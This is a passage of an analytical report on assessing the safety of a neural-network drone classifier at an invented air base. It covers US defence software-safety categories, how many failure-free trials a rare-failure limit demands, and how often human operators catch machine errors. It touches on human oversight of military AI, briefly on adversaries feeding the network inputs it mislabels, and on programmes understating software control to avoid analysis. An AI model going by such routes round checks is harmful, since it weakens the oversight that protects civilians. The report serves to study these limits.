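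A contractor might claim category 4, arguing that the network only advises and that nothing happens if the operator does nothing. That argument should fail, because category 4 is for "safety-related" information, and the department uses that term only for Marginal and Negligible mishaps. However, the index table has an entry for category 4 with a Catastrophic mishap, so the argument can't be ruled out entirely. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a paper from two US Navy weapons centres, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) treat category 3 as the best available for software that gives safety-critical information about a potentially fatal hazard.

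If reviewers accept category 3, the team no longer has to analyse the code. If the team skips all the tasks, it records a Serious risk instead of a High one. The definition of category 3 does not specify what share of the software's errors the operator must catch. Suppose that, for every 10,000 civil tracks, the software raises 50 false alarms and the commander accepts one wrongful engagement. An operator who stops 49 of the false alarms would meet that limit, while one who stops only 25 would allow 25 wrongful engagements. The software would be in the same category with either operator.

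An appendix to the standard counts people and devices as equivalent safeguards. It grades a software defect by the number of safeguards left between the defect and a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High with none left, Serious with one "independent functioning interlock or human action", Medium with two and Low with three. By that count, requiring a second person to approve each engagement would lower the air base's risk from Serious to Medium, even if both people looked at the same screen and tended to make the same mistakes. The appendix is only guidance, but Smith's slides recommend its table for assessing software's contribution to risk.

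The department does require programmes to validate the effectiveness of every safeguard they choose, and a strict reviewer could use that rule to insist on a trial of the operators. But programmes may use analysis, demonstration or inspection instead of testing, and the standard sets no minimum success rate. A diagram in the appendix lists manuals and training as the way to verify the operator's part. These show that the operator has been taught what to do, which is much easier to establish than how often the operator does it correctly. The UK Ministry of Defence's residual risk ratings have a similar gap, because they assume that controls work as intended.

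The department also ranks safeguards by effectiveness, from designing the hazard out, through engineered devices and warnings, down to procedures and training. It advises against relying on procedures and training alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards. In the example, the only safeguard is a trained operator following an approval procedure, which looks very much like a safeguard of this last kind.

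### What the rigor tasks can show about a neural network

At an index of 1, the team would have to analyse the network's requirements, architecture, design and code. These tasks were devised for programs that people write line by line, and some are far more useful than others for a trained network.

Requirements analysis can still establish whether the team has specified the right behaviour. For instance, an analyst might notice that nobody specified what the network should do with a track that has no camera image. It is harder to trace a requirement to the software that fulfils it. The department expects engineers to map each safety function to a module of code. They can map "tell hostile drones from other traffic" to the network as a whole, but not to specific parts of it, for the reasons in the previous section.

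Architecture and design analysis is as useful for a network as for any other software, because it examines the system around the network. Engineers can check that no signal reaches the weapon without the operator's consent, that a classifier crash leaves the weapon safe, and that an old camera image cannot pass as a new one. They can find a serious fault, such as a way around the approval step, without understanding the network. But they cannot use this analysis to determine whether a particular label will be right.

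Code analysis can find only some of a neural network's faults. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, and a reviewer may find that it scales the radar data wrongly or runs out of memory. But the labels are determined by numerical values from training, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing by reading them. Nagy and Sivapragasam say one open question for navy safety staff is what it means to analyse architecture, design or code when the developers have only a limited understanding of how the network works.

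The sharpest mismatch is in structural test coverage, which measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the code. Nagy and Sivapragasam cite a demanding version called modified condition/decision coverage as a task for index 1. For example, a rule might flag an object if it hovers and is either small or slow. Testers have to show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes only four well-chosen tests out of eight possible combinations of true and false. These tests have a good chance of exposing an error such as "and" written where the rule needs "or".

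A typical image classifier has no such rules in its code. It runs nearly all its instructions on every image, so a single test image can execute almost the whole program. Many networks do contain simple switches that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Testers could count each switch as a decision and require it to be on in one test and off in another. That might take few images, but a network with 1,000 switches can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) on-off patterns. Full coverage by this measure would leave nearly all of those patterns untested, and it would not show that any label was correct.

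Testing every input does not solve the problem either. Nagy and Sivapragasam accept that it is possible in theory for some designs but consider it almost impossible in practice, even for small systems. For example, a 10-by-10-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions.

Safety testing works on a neural network much as it does on other software, because testers only need inputs and correct answers. They can feed in recorded tracks, blank out a camera or supply values outside the expected range, then count the errors.

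Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that a team could probably not complete the full set of tasks for a learned function with an index of 1, in which case its risk would stay High under the standard. Until better methods of analysis exist, they propose reducing either the severity of the mishap or the software's control over it, and aiming for category 3. This is sensible if the operator or a conventional safety device really does stop errors. However, it also removes the code analysis from the required tasks without improving anyone's understanding of the network, and a programme that could not do the analysis has an obvious reason to find that its operator justifies the change.

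### Tasks written for learned systems

In the same navy paper, Nagy and Sivapragasam make six recommendations for filling the gap. They developed them on an invented system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient, and handing a package to the wrong person counts as Catastrophic. The first step is to decide which functions need special treatment. A function scores one point if its developers built it from approximations such as simulated data, and another if they built it from a sample of the cases it could meet. Any score above zero triggers further analysis. The air base's network would score at least one, because its training tracks are only a sample of those it could meet.

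The team then has to show that it needs machine learning, by considering whether ordinary code could do the job. It must also document whether a person or conventional technology could check the function. If neither can, it must describe the weaknesses of the method and where its training data came from. The remaining recommendations cover how to set out the hazards, what happens when the network receives corrupted inputs, and how well the training data match conditions in service. At the air base, engineers would have to say whether a failing camera produces tracks unlike those in the training set, and whether they can obtain enough realistic examples of that failure to train on.

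These questions address learned software far more directly than a review of its code would. But they have no pass marks, and a developer can answer many of them with a paragraph of explanation. The six recommendations also do not include measuring how often the human checker would catch an error. The invented system was still being built when the paper was written, so the paper could not yet show that the questions find faults other methods miss.

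The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a risk guideline from the European Defence Agency, lists nearly 20 risks. For most of them, it describes the damage they could do, the properties to measure and some remedies. One risk is that a system behaves unpredictably in rare critical situations. The group recommends collecting or simulating data on such situations, testing on them even if they are improbable, and monitoring the model in service. Another risk is that a model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence. The remedies for this include testing on data as close as possible to real conditions.

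An engineer at the air base could use the list to check that the team had forgotten nothing. It would not help much in deciding whether the network was good enough, because this part of the guideline has no scale of likelihood or severity. It lists robustness and reliability as properties to measure but sets no values for them, and the group writes that defence still needs rules that define risk levels by autonomy, likelihood and severity. The only entry about operators concerns those who lose their skills by relying on the system, and its remedy is continuous training with and without the AI. It does not cover operators who keep their skills but accept a wrong recommendation.

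British contractors work under two standards that rely less on fixed lists. Def Stan 00-056 requires them to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Def Stan 00-055 adds requirements for software and programmable electronics. In principle this approach suits learned systems better, since a contractor can offer whatever evidence fits a neural network instead of a code analysis that makes no sense for it. It also relies more on the assessor, who has to judge whether the evidence is enough. If a contractor claimed in a safety case for the air base that the operator would stop the false alarms, the assessor would have to ask for proof.

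The American standard has changed little since 2012. Its one published amendment, Change 1 of 27 September 2023, added the protection of civilians to the text. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the Pentagon's plan behind the change called for safety reviews to consider features such as a pre-planned way to abort a weapon after launch, which could matter a good deal for human oversight. The changes Hales lists do not alter the software categories or the index.

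A fuller revision has been in preparation for some years. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. Revision F would go ahead only if the group recommended it and a standards council approved. The US Air Force would then write it in stages, with a Revision G after it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published Revision F, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E with Change 1 in a supplement dated 1 May. The department's engineering office calls it "imperative" to develop system safety engineering further to cope with autonomy and AI.

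### The case for the method

The department states that the index is not meant to measure risk, so much of this criticism is unfair. The index takes no account of how likely the software is to cause a mishap. A 1 means that the software needs more analysis and testing than software with a 4, not that the design is unacceptable. The index directs safety engineers' limited time to the functions that could kill someone with little chance of intervention.

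Leaving probability out also prevents an easy abuse. If the team could enter its own estimate, it might write down one in ten million for a failure that nobody had tested and read a Medium risk from the matrix. With the index, the team can get a lighter set of tasks only if the mishap is less severe or the software has less control, and reviewers can dispute both by looking at the design. Missing work counts against the system. An unattended network at the air base, with a code analysis that nobody can meaningfully complete, would be rated High, which fairly reflects how little anyone knows about it.

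The standard is harder to defend once the tasks are complete, because engineers then use the results to reassess the hazard's risk, which the department defines as a combination of severity and probability. The department holds that completing the tasks successfully may reduce the likelihood that the software contributes to a mishap. This is reasonable for a hand-written program, because people who read the code and trace the requirements find some of the faults that would have caused accidents. With a neural network in category 3, a team could complete the analysis of requirements, architecture and design without learning anything about which light aircraft the network will label hostile. Of the required tasks, only the safety testing bears directly on that, and the standard does not specify how many tests are enough.

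## How much testing a rare failure demands

When a commander states a target as a rate, a calculation gives the number of tests needed to check it. In the invented example, the air base's commander accepts at most 1 wrongful engagement per 10,000 civil tracks. To show with 95% confidence that the network and the operator together stay below that rate, the base needs 29,956 civil tracks in a row without a wrongful engagement. At the illustrative rate of 10,000 civil tracks a year, that would take about three years. The calculation also rests on assumptions that are unlikely to hold at a base at war.

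### Counting failure-free trials

Call the failure rate that the commander wants to rule out p. A system that really fails at rate p gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Since a bad system can pass a short test by luck, testers choose n so that a system with failure rate p would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

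Here ln is the natural logarithm. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3 divided by p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 10,000 tracks a year (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 years |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 300 years |

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test no more than one time in twenty. The probability that a system that has passed really has a failure rate below the limit also depends on what anyone knew about it beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%.

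Good systems can also fail the test. A base with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 meets the commander's limit but would fail 95% of the time. It would need a true rate of about 1 in 43,000 to have an even chance of passing, and about 1 in 284,000 to have a 90% chance. If the commander had decided in advance to tolerate one wrongful engagement, the test would need about 47,400 tracks.

The base can save time by testing the operator separately. In the illustrative figures, the network labels 1 in 200 civil tracks as hostile, so the operator may let through at most 1 in 50 of these false alarms. By the same formula, catching 149 false alarms in a row would show that the operator meets this limit. Live traffic would take about three years to produce that many, but testers could present them much faster in a staged trial.

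### What testing can reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such testing would take for flight computers. They used a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to an average of 10 billion hours between failures. With one unit on test, engineers would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 units they would still wait 114 years, and budgets rarely cover more than ten units.

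Fixing faults as testing reveals them does not shorten the wait enough, because the faults that cause the most failures are found first and those that remain are rare. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. They extrapolated that the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed, but that the last of these would take 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the total time on test grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure less than quadrupled.

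These results do not rule out showing by testing that a system meets the commander's target. The target allows about one wrongful engagement a year, or one in 8,760 hours. Butler and Finelli class that as moderate reliability, well below the levels they consider impossible to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because armed forces weigh accidents against protection from the enemy. In their later *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what can be demonstrated, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. How low a failure rate testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the money.

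A base short of time might try to avoid the long test by measuring two safeguards separately and multiplying their error rates. This works only if the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, each of which failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. Over a million inputs, different versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A short test can easily miss these joint failures. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show no joint failure, and a tester who assumes independence will report a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

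Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every version. A blurred track at dusk may well be difficult for both the network and the operator. The 149 false alarms in the operator's trial must therefore be ones this network produced, not civil tracks picked at random.

### How defence breaks the assumptions

The formula assumes that the trials come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability belongs to a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. An air base can record plenty of civil traffic in peacetime, but in war most of it may disappear, leaving medical helicopters flying low with their transponders off while somebody jams the radar. Suppose that only 60 of the 30,000 test tracks resemble wartime traffic.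 Sixty tracks without a failure show only that the wartime failure rate is below about 1 in 20.

European and British defence bodies are aware of the problem. The TAID Working Group lists "data frugality" among the issues defence has to manage to trust AI. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse and mitigate any differences between the test environment and the final operational system. But teams can analyse only the differences they know about, and a future war will bring some they don't.

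Trials also have to be independent, and tracks often are not. If the same 600 aircraft each pass the base 50 times, they produce 30,000 tracks. But if the network always treats a given aircraft the same way, the base has in effect run only 600 trials, and a clean result rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 200. Statisticians correct for partial dependence by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each cluster and r is the correlation within a cluster. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 30,000 tracks to the equivalent of about 5,100 independent ones, enough to rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,700. Language models' errors can also cluster, as the bursts of civilian strikes in Drinkall's simulations showed.

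The calculation also requires the system to stay the same throughout the test. Sofia and colleagues describe a mismatch between defence platforms, which armed forces buy over decades, and AI models, which developers have to update within days or hours. If the air base updated its network monthly, each version would process about 830 civil tracks before it was replaced. A month without failures would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 280.

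Whether the count has to restart after an update is a matter of judgement. For safety-critical software, Littlewood and Strigini lean towards a restart, because a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount and only a long period of running without failure can show that it has not. This seems right for a neural network, because retraining has side effects. A tester might object that most updates are small and that discarding three years of evidence is wasteful.

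Testers can at least replay the recorded tracks through the new version, which takes little time. But if developers keep adjusting the network until it passes, the recordings become part of its training and no longer show how it handles unfamiliar tracks. The UK Ministry of Defence requires separate data for training, testing and verification, and expects a different team to do the verification. With monthly updates, that team needs a steady supply of tracks the developers have never seen.

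Finally, the formula assumes that nobody chooses the inputs, but an enemy will look for the drones and flight paths that the network gets wrong. The enemy may also want a wrongful engagement, and could fly a drone close behind an airliner to provoke one.

Testers can respond by attacking the system themselves. If a skilled team spends three months trying to fool the network and fails, the commander learns something about how much effort an attack would take. Testers cannot convert that result into a failure rate, because an enemy may be more skilled or may try something else. The UK Ministry of Defence demands assurance for situations outside the operating envelope, including those an adversary causes, but leaves each project to decide how much confidence is enough.

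### The dangerous group behind the average

A test can satisfy every assumption and still give a misleading result if the errors are concentrated in one kind of track. The table below divides the air base's 10,000 civil tracks into two groups, again with illustrative figures.

| Civil tracks | Number | Wrongly labelled hostile | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragliders | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All others | 9,900 | 10 | 0.1% |
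| Total | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

A supplier could truthfully report an accuracy of 99.5% on civil traffic even if the network had a two in five chance of mislabelling a paraglider. The average also depends on the mix of traffic. A paragliding competition that added 500 paraglider tracks in a week would produce 200 false alarms, four times as many as the base normally gets in a year, although the network had not changed.

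The remedy is to test each group separately, which multiplies the work. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 on paragliders alone, testers need 2,995 paraglider tracks without an error. At 100 tracks a year, that would take 30 years. They could hire paraglider pilots to fly past the base, but paragliders would then make up a far larger share of the test than of normal traffic, so testers would have to weight the results to calculate the overall error rate. The UK Ministry of Defence recognises that rare classes may have to be over-represented in the data for similar reasons.

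Testers also have to know which groups to test separately, and with a learned system they can rarely guess. Testing twenty groups to a limit of 1 in 1,000 each would take about 60,000 tracks, and the important failures might still be in a group that wasn't tested separately.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials. At a tenth of a second per track, the speed Butler and Finelli assume in one of their examples, a computer could run 3 million simulated tracks in three and a half days. They accept that a system can be tested to very low failure rates if it decides slowly in service but runs quickly on a test bench. They do not expect this to help with flight control, where the computer makes about ten decisions a second. A system that judges a few dozen civil tracks a day at an air base is a much better candidate.

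By 2011 computers had become cheap enough that Littlewood and Strigini agreed very long simulated tests were feasible. They argued that the doubt then concerns the test equipment and the "oracle", the part of the test that decides whether each answer is correct. If engineers think there is a 10% chance that their simulator misrepresents paragliders in some way that matters, a billion runs without a failure will not raise their confidence much above 90%. Simulation also speeds up only the network's part of the test, because the operator still needs real time to look at each alarm.

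Engineers can also use what they already know through Bayesian statistics, starting with a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it with the test results. For someone with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of running another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀ this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000.

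Prior knowledge changes the formula to ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ, where a and b describe the earlier belief. In effect, b adds hours that the testers did not have to run. The air base could count tracks the same way. If the engineers treated experience at a similar base as equivalent to 20,000 clean tracks, the air base would need only about 10,000 of its own.

The conclusion then depends on whether that credit is justified. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure the similarity between two pieces of software, or between the problems they solve. A good record with a development method helps less than one might expect. On their assumptions, a method that has succeeded ten times out of ten still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing the next time. In another of their examples, engineers want an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for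 only a thousand. They essentially have to believe in the million hours before they start testing. The approach is still worth using because it makes the team write down its assumptions, and a reviewer can then challenge the figure of 20,000.

Repeated runs of the same input measure run-to-run variation, which matters for language models. If a model gives dangerous advice once in every 100 answers to a certain prompt, a tester who asks once will usually miss it, while 299 acceptable answers in a row would rule out a rate of 1 in 100 for that prompt at 95% confidence. But running 300 prompts 100 times each takes 30,000 runs and covers only 300 situations. Repeated runs add no information about a network that always labels the same track the same way.

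The last alternative is to compare the new system with what it replaces. The UK Ministry of Defence allows teams to show that performance is "Globally At Least Equivalent" if the existing targets are acceptable. In its example, AI that plans vehicle routes should carry no greater risk of failure than a person planning them. This is often fairer than an absolute limit, because refusing an imperfect machine may leave something worse in place. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the current risk because surgeons also make mistakes.

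Comparing a new system with the old one is efficient when failures are common, because testers can run both on the same tracks and examine only those where the results differ. For rare failures, the old system's rate is often unknown too. If the air base's previous crew handled 10,000 civil tracks without a wrongful engagement, their true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 3,300. The base could then field a system with a failure rate three times the commander's limit, and nobody could show that it was worse than the crew.

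The word "globally" also suggests that an improvement in one area may make up for a decline in another. A network that halved the total number of wrongful engagements but concentrated the rest on paragliders might pass. A new system with the same error rate can also cause more harm if it is used more. Software that let the base engage ten times as many targets at the same error rate would cause ten times as many wrongful engagements. This increase would be visible in a comparison of errors per year, but not per decision.

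### American testing guidance and capacity

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, DoDD 3000.09, already addresses some of these difficulties. It calls for realistic operational testing, including against adversaries who adapt, and for further testing after changes to a system. It does not prescribe a number of trials or a level of confidence, so testers and programme managers have to decide both for each weapon. The update the White House ordered may change these rules.

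Much therefore depends on independent testers with the time and knowledge to question a programme's test plan. In the Pentagon, that is the job of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025.

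The article draws on a report published on 30 June 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which investigated the Patriot failure under an earlier name. The test office had overseen between 237 and 266 programmes for several years, but the number fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes that left its oversight had finished testing or been cancelled, so the cuts do not explain the whole fall. In February 2026 the office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding. Its staff told the auditors that they had become responsible for more weapons, often outside their own fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That is a serious gap for learned systems, because jamming is one of the conditions most likely to make test data unrepresentative. The auditors warned that weapons could reach troops with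 undocumented shortfalls, but they identified no case of this happening.

Hegseth has defended faster fielding as the Pentagon's deliberate choice to accept more risk in acquisition in order to reduce risk in operations. This trade-off can be reasonable when troops urgently need a weapon and will report its faults quickly. The argument is less convincing for failures as rare as 1 in 10,000, which a unit may not see for months and may not attribute to the software.

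The test office has since taken its reports off its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation, as Military Times reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. A defence official told another outlet that foreign adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. An enemy looking for inputs on which a system fails would benefit from its test results. But the office also withdrew reports that had been public for years, which adversaries have had ample time to copy.

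## How often a human supervisor catches the machine's errors

The air base can meet its commander's limit only if the operator stops nearly all of the network's errors. The conditional miss rate is the share of the machine's errors that the human supervisor fails to catch. It counts only cases in which the machine was already wrong, and multiplying it by the machine's error rate gives the rate of harm:

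rate of harmful outcomes = machine's error rate × conditional miss rate

For example, if the machine makes an error on 1 in 200 civil tracks and the limit is 1 wrongful engagement per 10,000 civil tracks, the operator may miss at most 2% of the errors.

| Conditional miss rate | Wrongful engagements per 1,000 civil tracks | Wrongful engagements a year, at 10,000 civil tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 1 |
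| 10% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 60% | 3 | 30 |

An operator who misses 10% of the machine's errors allows five times as many wrongful engagements as the commander permits. A miss rate of 60% is plausible if the operator sees only the data that caused the network's error.

An operator can have both high overall accuracy and a high conditional miss rate. Suppose the network makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 concern real drones and 50 are false alarms. An operator who approves all of them without looking is right 95% of the time but has a conditional miss rate of 100%. Refusing all of them would reduce that rate to zero but leave the base undefended, so the base also has to count the real drones that its operators refuse to engage.

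Hostile drones that the network labels "other" need to be counted separately, because operators will miss nearly all of them unless they also watch the raw radar and camera data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says automatic targeting picks up less than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Military Times, 2026).

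To prevent harm, an operator who notices an error must also decide to act on it and do so in time. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. If the operator notices 99% of false alarms, decides to refuse 99% of those, and gets 99% of those refusals through in time, about 3% of the false alarms still cause harm, which is more than the air base's 2%.

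Even a good operator could easily fail the trial that would demonstrate the 2% limit, which requires catching all 149 staged errors. An operator with a true miss rate of 1% would have a 22% chance of passing. If the testers decide beforehand to tolerate one miss, they need 236 staged errors.

### Why the miss rate rises

In the illustrative figures, the network produces 50 false alarms a year, or about one a week. If five crews share the work, each crew sees about ten a year. People are bad at finding things they rarely see. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005) tested volunteers on finding tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did.

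The staged trial is too easy, because an operator who meets 149 false alarms in two days will soon expect them and will probably catch a larger share of them than in an ordinary month. Testers could hide the staged errors in normal traffic at three a week, but the trial would then take almost a year, and they would have to make sure that a staged alarm could never release a weapon.

The effect of workload is easier to calculate. Suppose the network makes 40 recommendations in a busy hour and each takes two minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take one operator 80 minutes, so the operator can check only 30 within the hour. If the operator approves the other ten unread and errors are spread evenly, at least 25% of the errors will be missed, however carefully the operator checks the rest. If the operator refuses the ten unread, a quarter of the real drones go unopposed.

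Even a workload that fits into the hour can cause delays. With 25 recommendations an hour, the operator has 50 minutes of work. Recommendations that arrive at random sometimes come close together, and the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of five minutes before the operator looks at each one. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers six kilometres in that time. With 15 recommendations an hour, the average wait falls to one minute. Drones in a swarm attack would arrive closer together than they would at random, so the real delays would be longer.

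The US military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, warns against over-reliance on AI output and also says that algorithms can process intelligence "at a scale and speed far exceeding human capacity", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The two statements are hard to reconcile if a person is supposed to check everything the algorithms produce. The doctrine also envisages systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, so a recommendation that nobody reads goes ahead by default.

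Time pressure can remove the chance to intervene altogether. The TAID Working Group describes a hypothetical drone operator who attacks an armoured vehicle while the enemy is jamming radio signals. She must decide before the signal fails whether to switch on autonomous engagement. The software cannot tell friend from foe, and dust clouds may confuse it. She confirms the mode and the target, and then the video feed cuts out while the drone is still several hundred metres from the vehicle. She can no longer abort the attack. She approved the action beforehand, as the rules for such systems might well require, but she could not have caught any error in the final approach.

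The biggest obstacle may be that the operator has to judge the network's false alarms from the same radar and camera data that produced them. *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025) makes the same point: "Oversight alone can’t catch what it can’t see." The post, by the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a British partnership, is opinion and presents no data.

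Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, can be used to calculate what share of real drones an operator will reject while trying to screen out false alarms. Suppose the operator's impression of how hostile each object looks can be written as a number. These numbers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for false alarms and d for real drones. The operator approves every alarm above some cut-off. To let through only 2% of false alarms, the operator has to set the cut-off at 2.05, and the share of real drones that fall below it depends on d.

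| Separation between real drones and false alarms (d) | Real drones refused at a 2% miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 3% |

If the evidence on the screen barely distinguishes real threats from false ones, ordering the operator to be more careful reduces wrongful engagements but lets more attacks succeed. To reduce both, the operator needs better evidence or more skill in reading it.

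### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can raise the rate at which operators miss errors, even when they have enough information to see them.

Radiology offers one of the clearest measurements. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who graded breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced graded about 46% correctly and the least experienced about 20%, so their miss rates were roughly 55% and 80%. The bias does not explain all of these mistakes, because the radiologists would have misjudged some scans without any suggestion. Still, even the most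 experienced group's miss rate was far above 2%.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or to an adversary. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make some operators more likely to over-rely on AI. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no training in air defence and nothing at stake, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a real crew.

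*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians regard as small. Combinations lost performance on decisions, such as classifying images, and gained on creating content. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

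The experiments mostly scored average accuracy, so that last result is not enough to justify removing the operator. An operator who refuses some correct recommendations but stops a few disastrous ones could lower the average and still be worth having. At the air base, refusing to engage a drone and shooting down a light aircraft are both errors, but the commander may weigh them very differently.

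In at least one military task, human analysts have outperformed the software, correctly identifying objects 84% of the time against about 60% for Maven, the US targeting platform, according to Pentagon figures cited by Military Times. Analysts this accurate should be able to improve on Maven's output, but the 84% covers all objects, including easy ones, so it is weak evidence of how accurate they are on the objects Maven gets wrong. If analysts missed even 16% of the air base network's false alarms, the base would have eight wrongful engagements a year.

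The US Air Force tested AI-generated plans in 2025 in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming. Battle managers solved the same kinds of problem with and without the software. After the second sprint, the service reported that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams without it, with similar error rates. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that September that the generated plans were not necessarily all viable. For the third sprint, the service reported that 97% of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48% of those made by people.

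These figures come from the organisation developing the method, and they measure the quality of the plans. A supervisor also needs to know how many of the bad plans the officers would have approved. If a staff that used to write 10 options now receives 300 and 3% are unworkable, it has to find nine bad plans with far less time to check each option. Public experiments that count how many machine errors serving personnel catch are hard to find, so defence has to rely on figures from studies of doctors, students and survey volunteers.

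### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to engage a missile in 1991, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, one shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft had not answered the electronic query that identifies friendly forces. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

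The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. That made sense against heavy missile attacks, but during the main fighting the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights per missile, and many chances to misread each flight, even a very low error rate could lead Patriot to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

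In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, examined the crews' part and blamed the way the army had automated the system and trained people to run it. Designers had automated functions without working out what the crew would still have to do, which left operators watching a machine that was nearly always right. Training relied on drills with expected answers, so crews had little practice in recognising when the system was wrong. Hawley argued that supervising an automated weapon takes more expertise than operating a manual one, because the supervisor has to understand both the air battle and the machine's weaknesses. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado also criticised the training for concentrating on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms.

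Two shootdowns are not enough to calculate how often Patriot crews miss the machine's errors, because nobody has published a count of the false tracks they correctly ignored. That number may be large. The Tornado case shows how a safeguard can fail at the same time as the classifier. The identification query could have exposed the false classification, but the aircraft did not answer, which appeared to confirm that classification.

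### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

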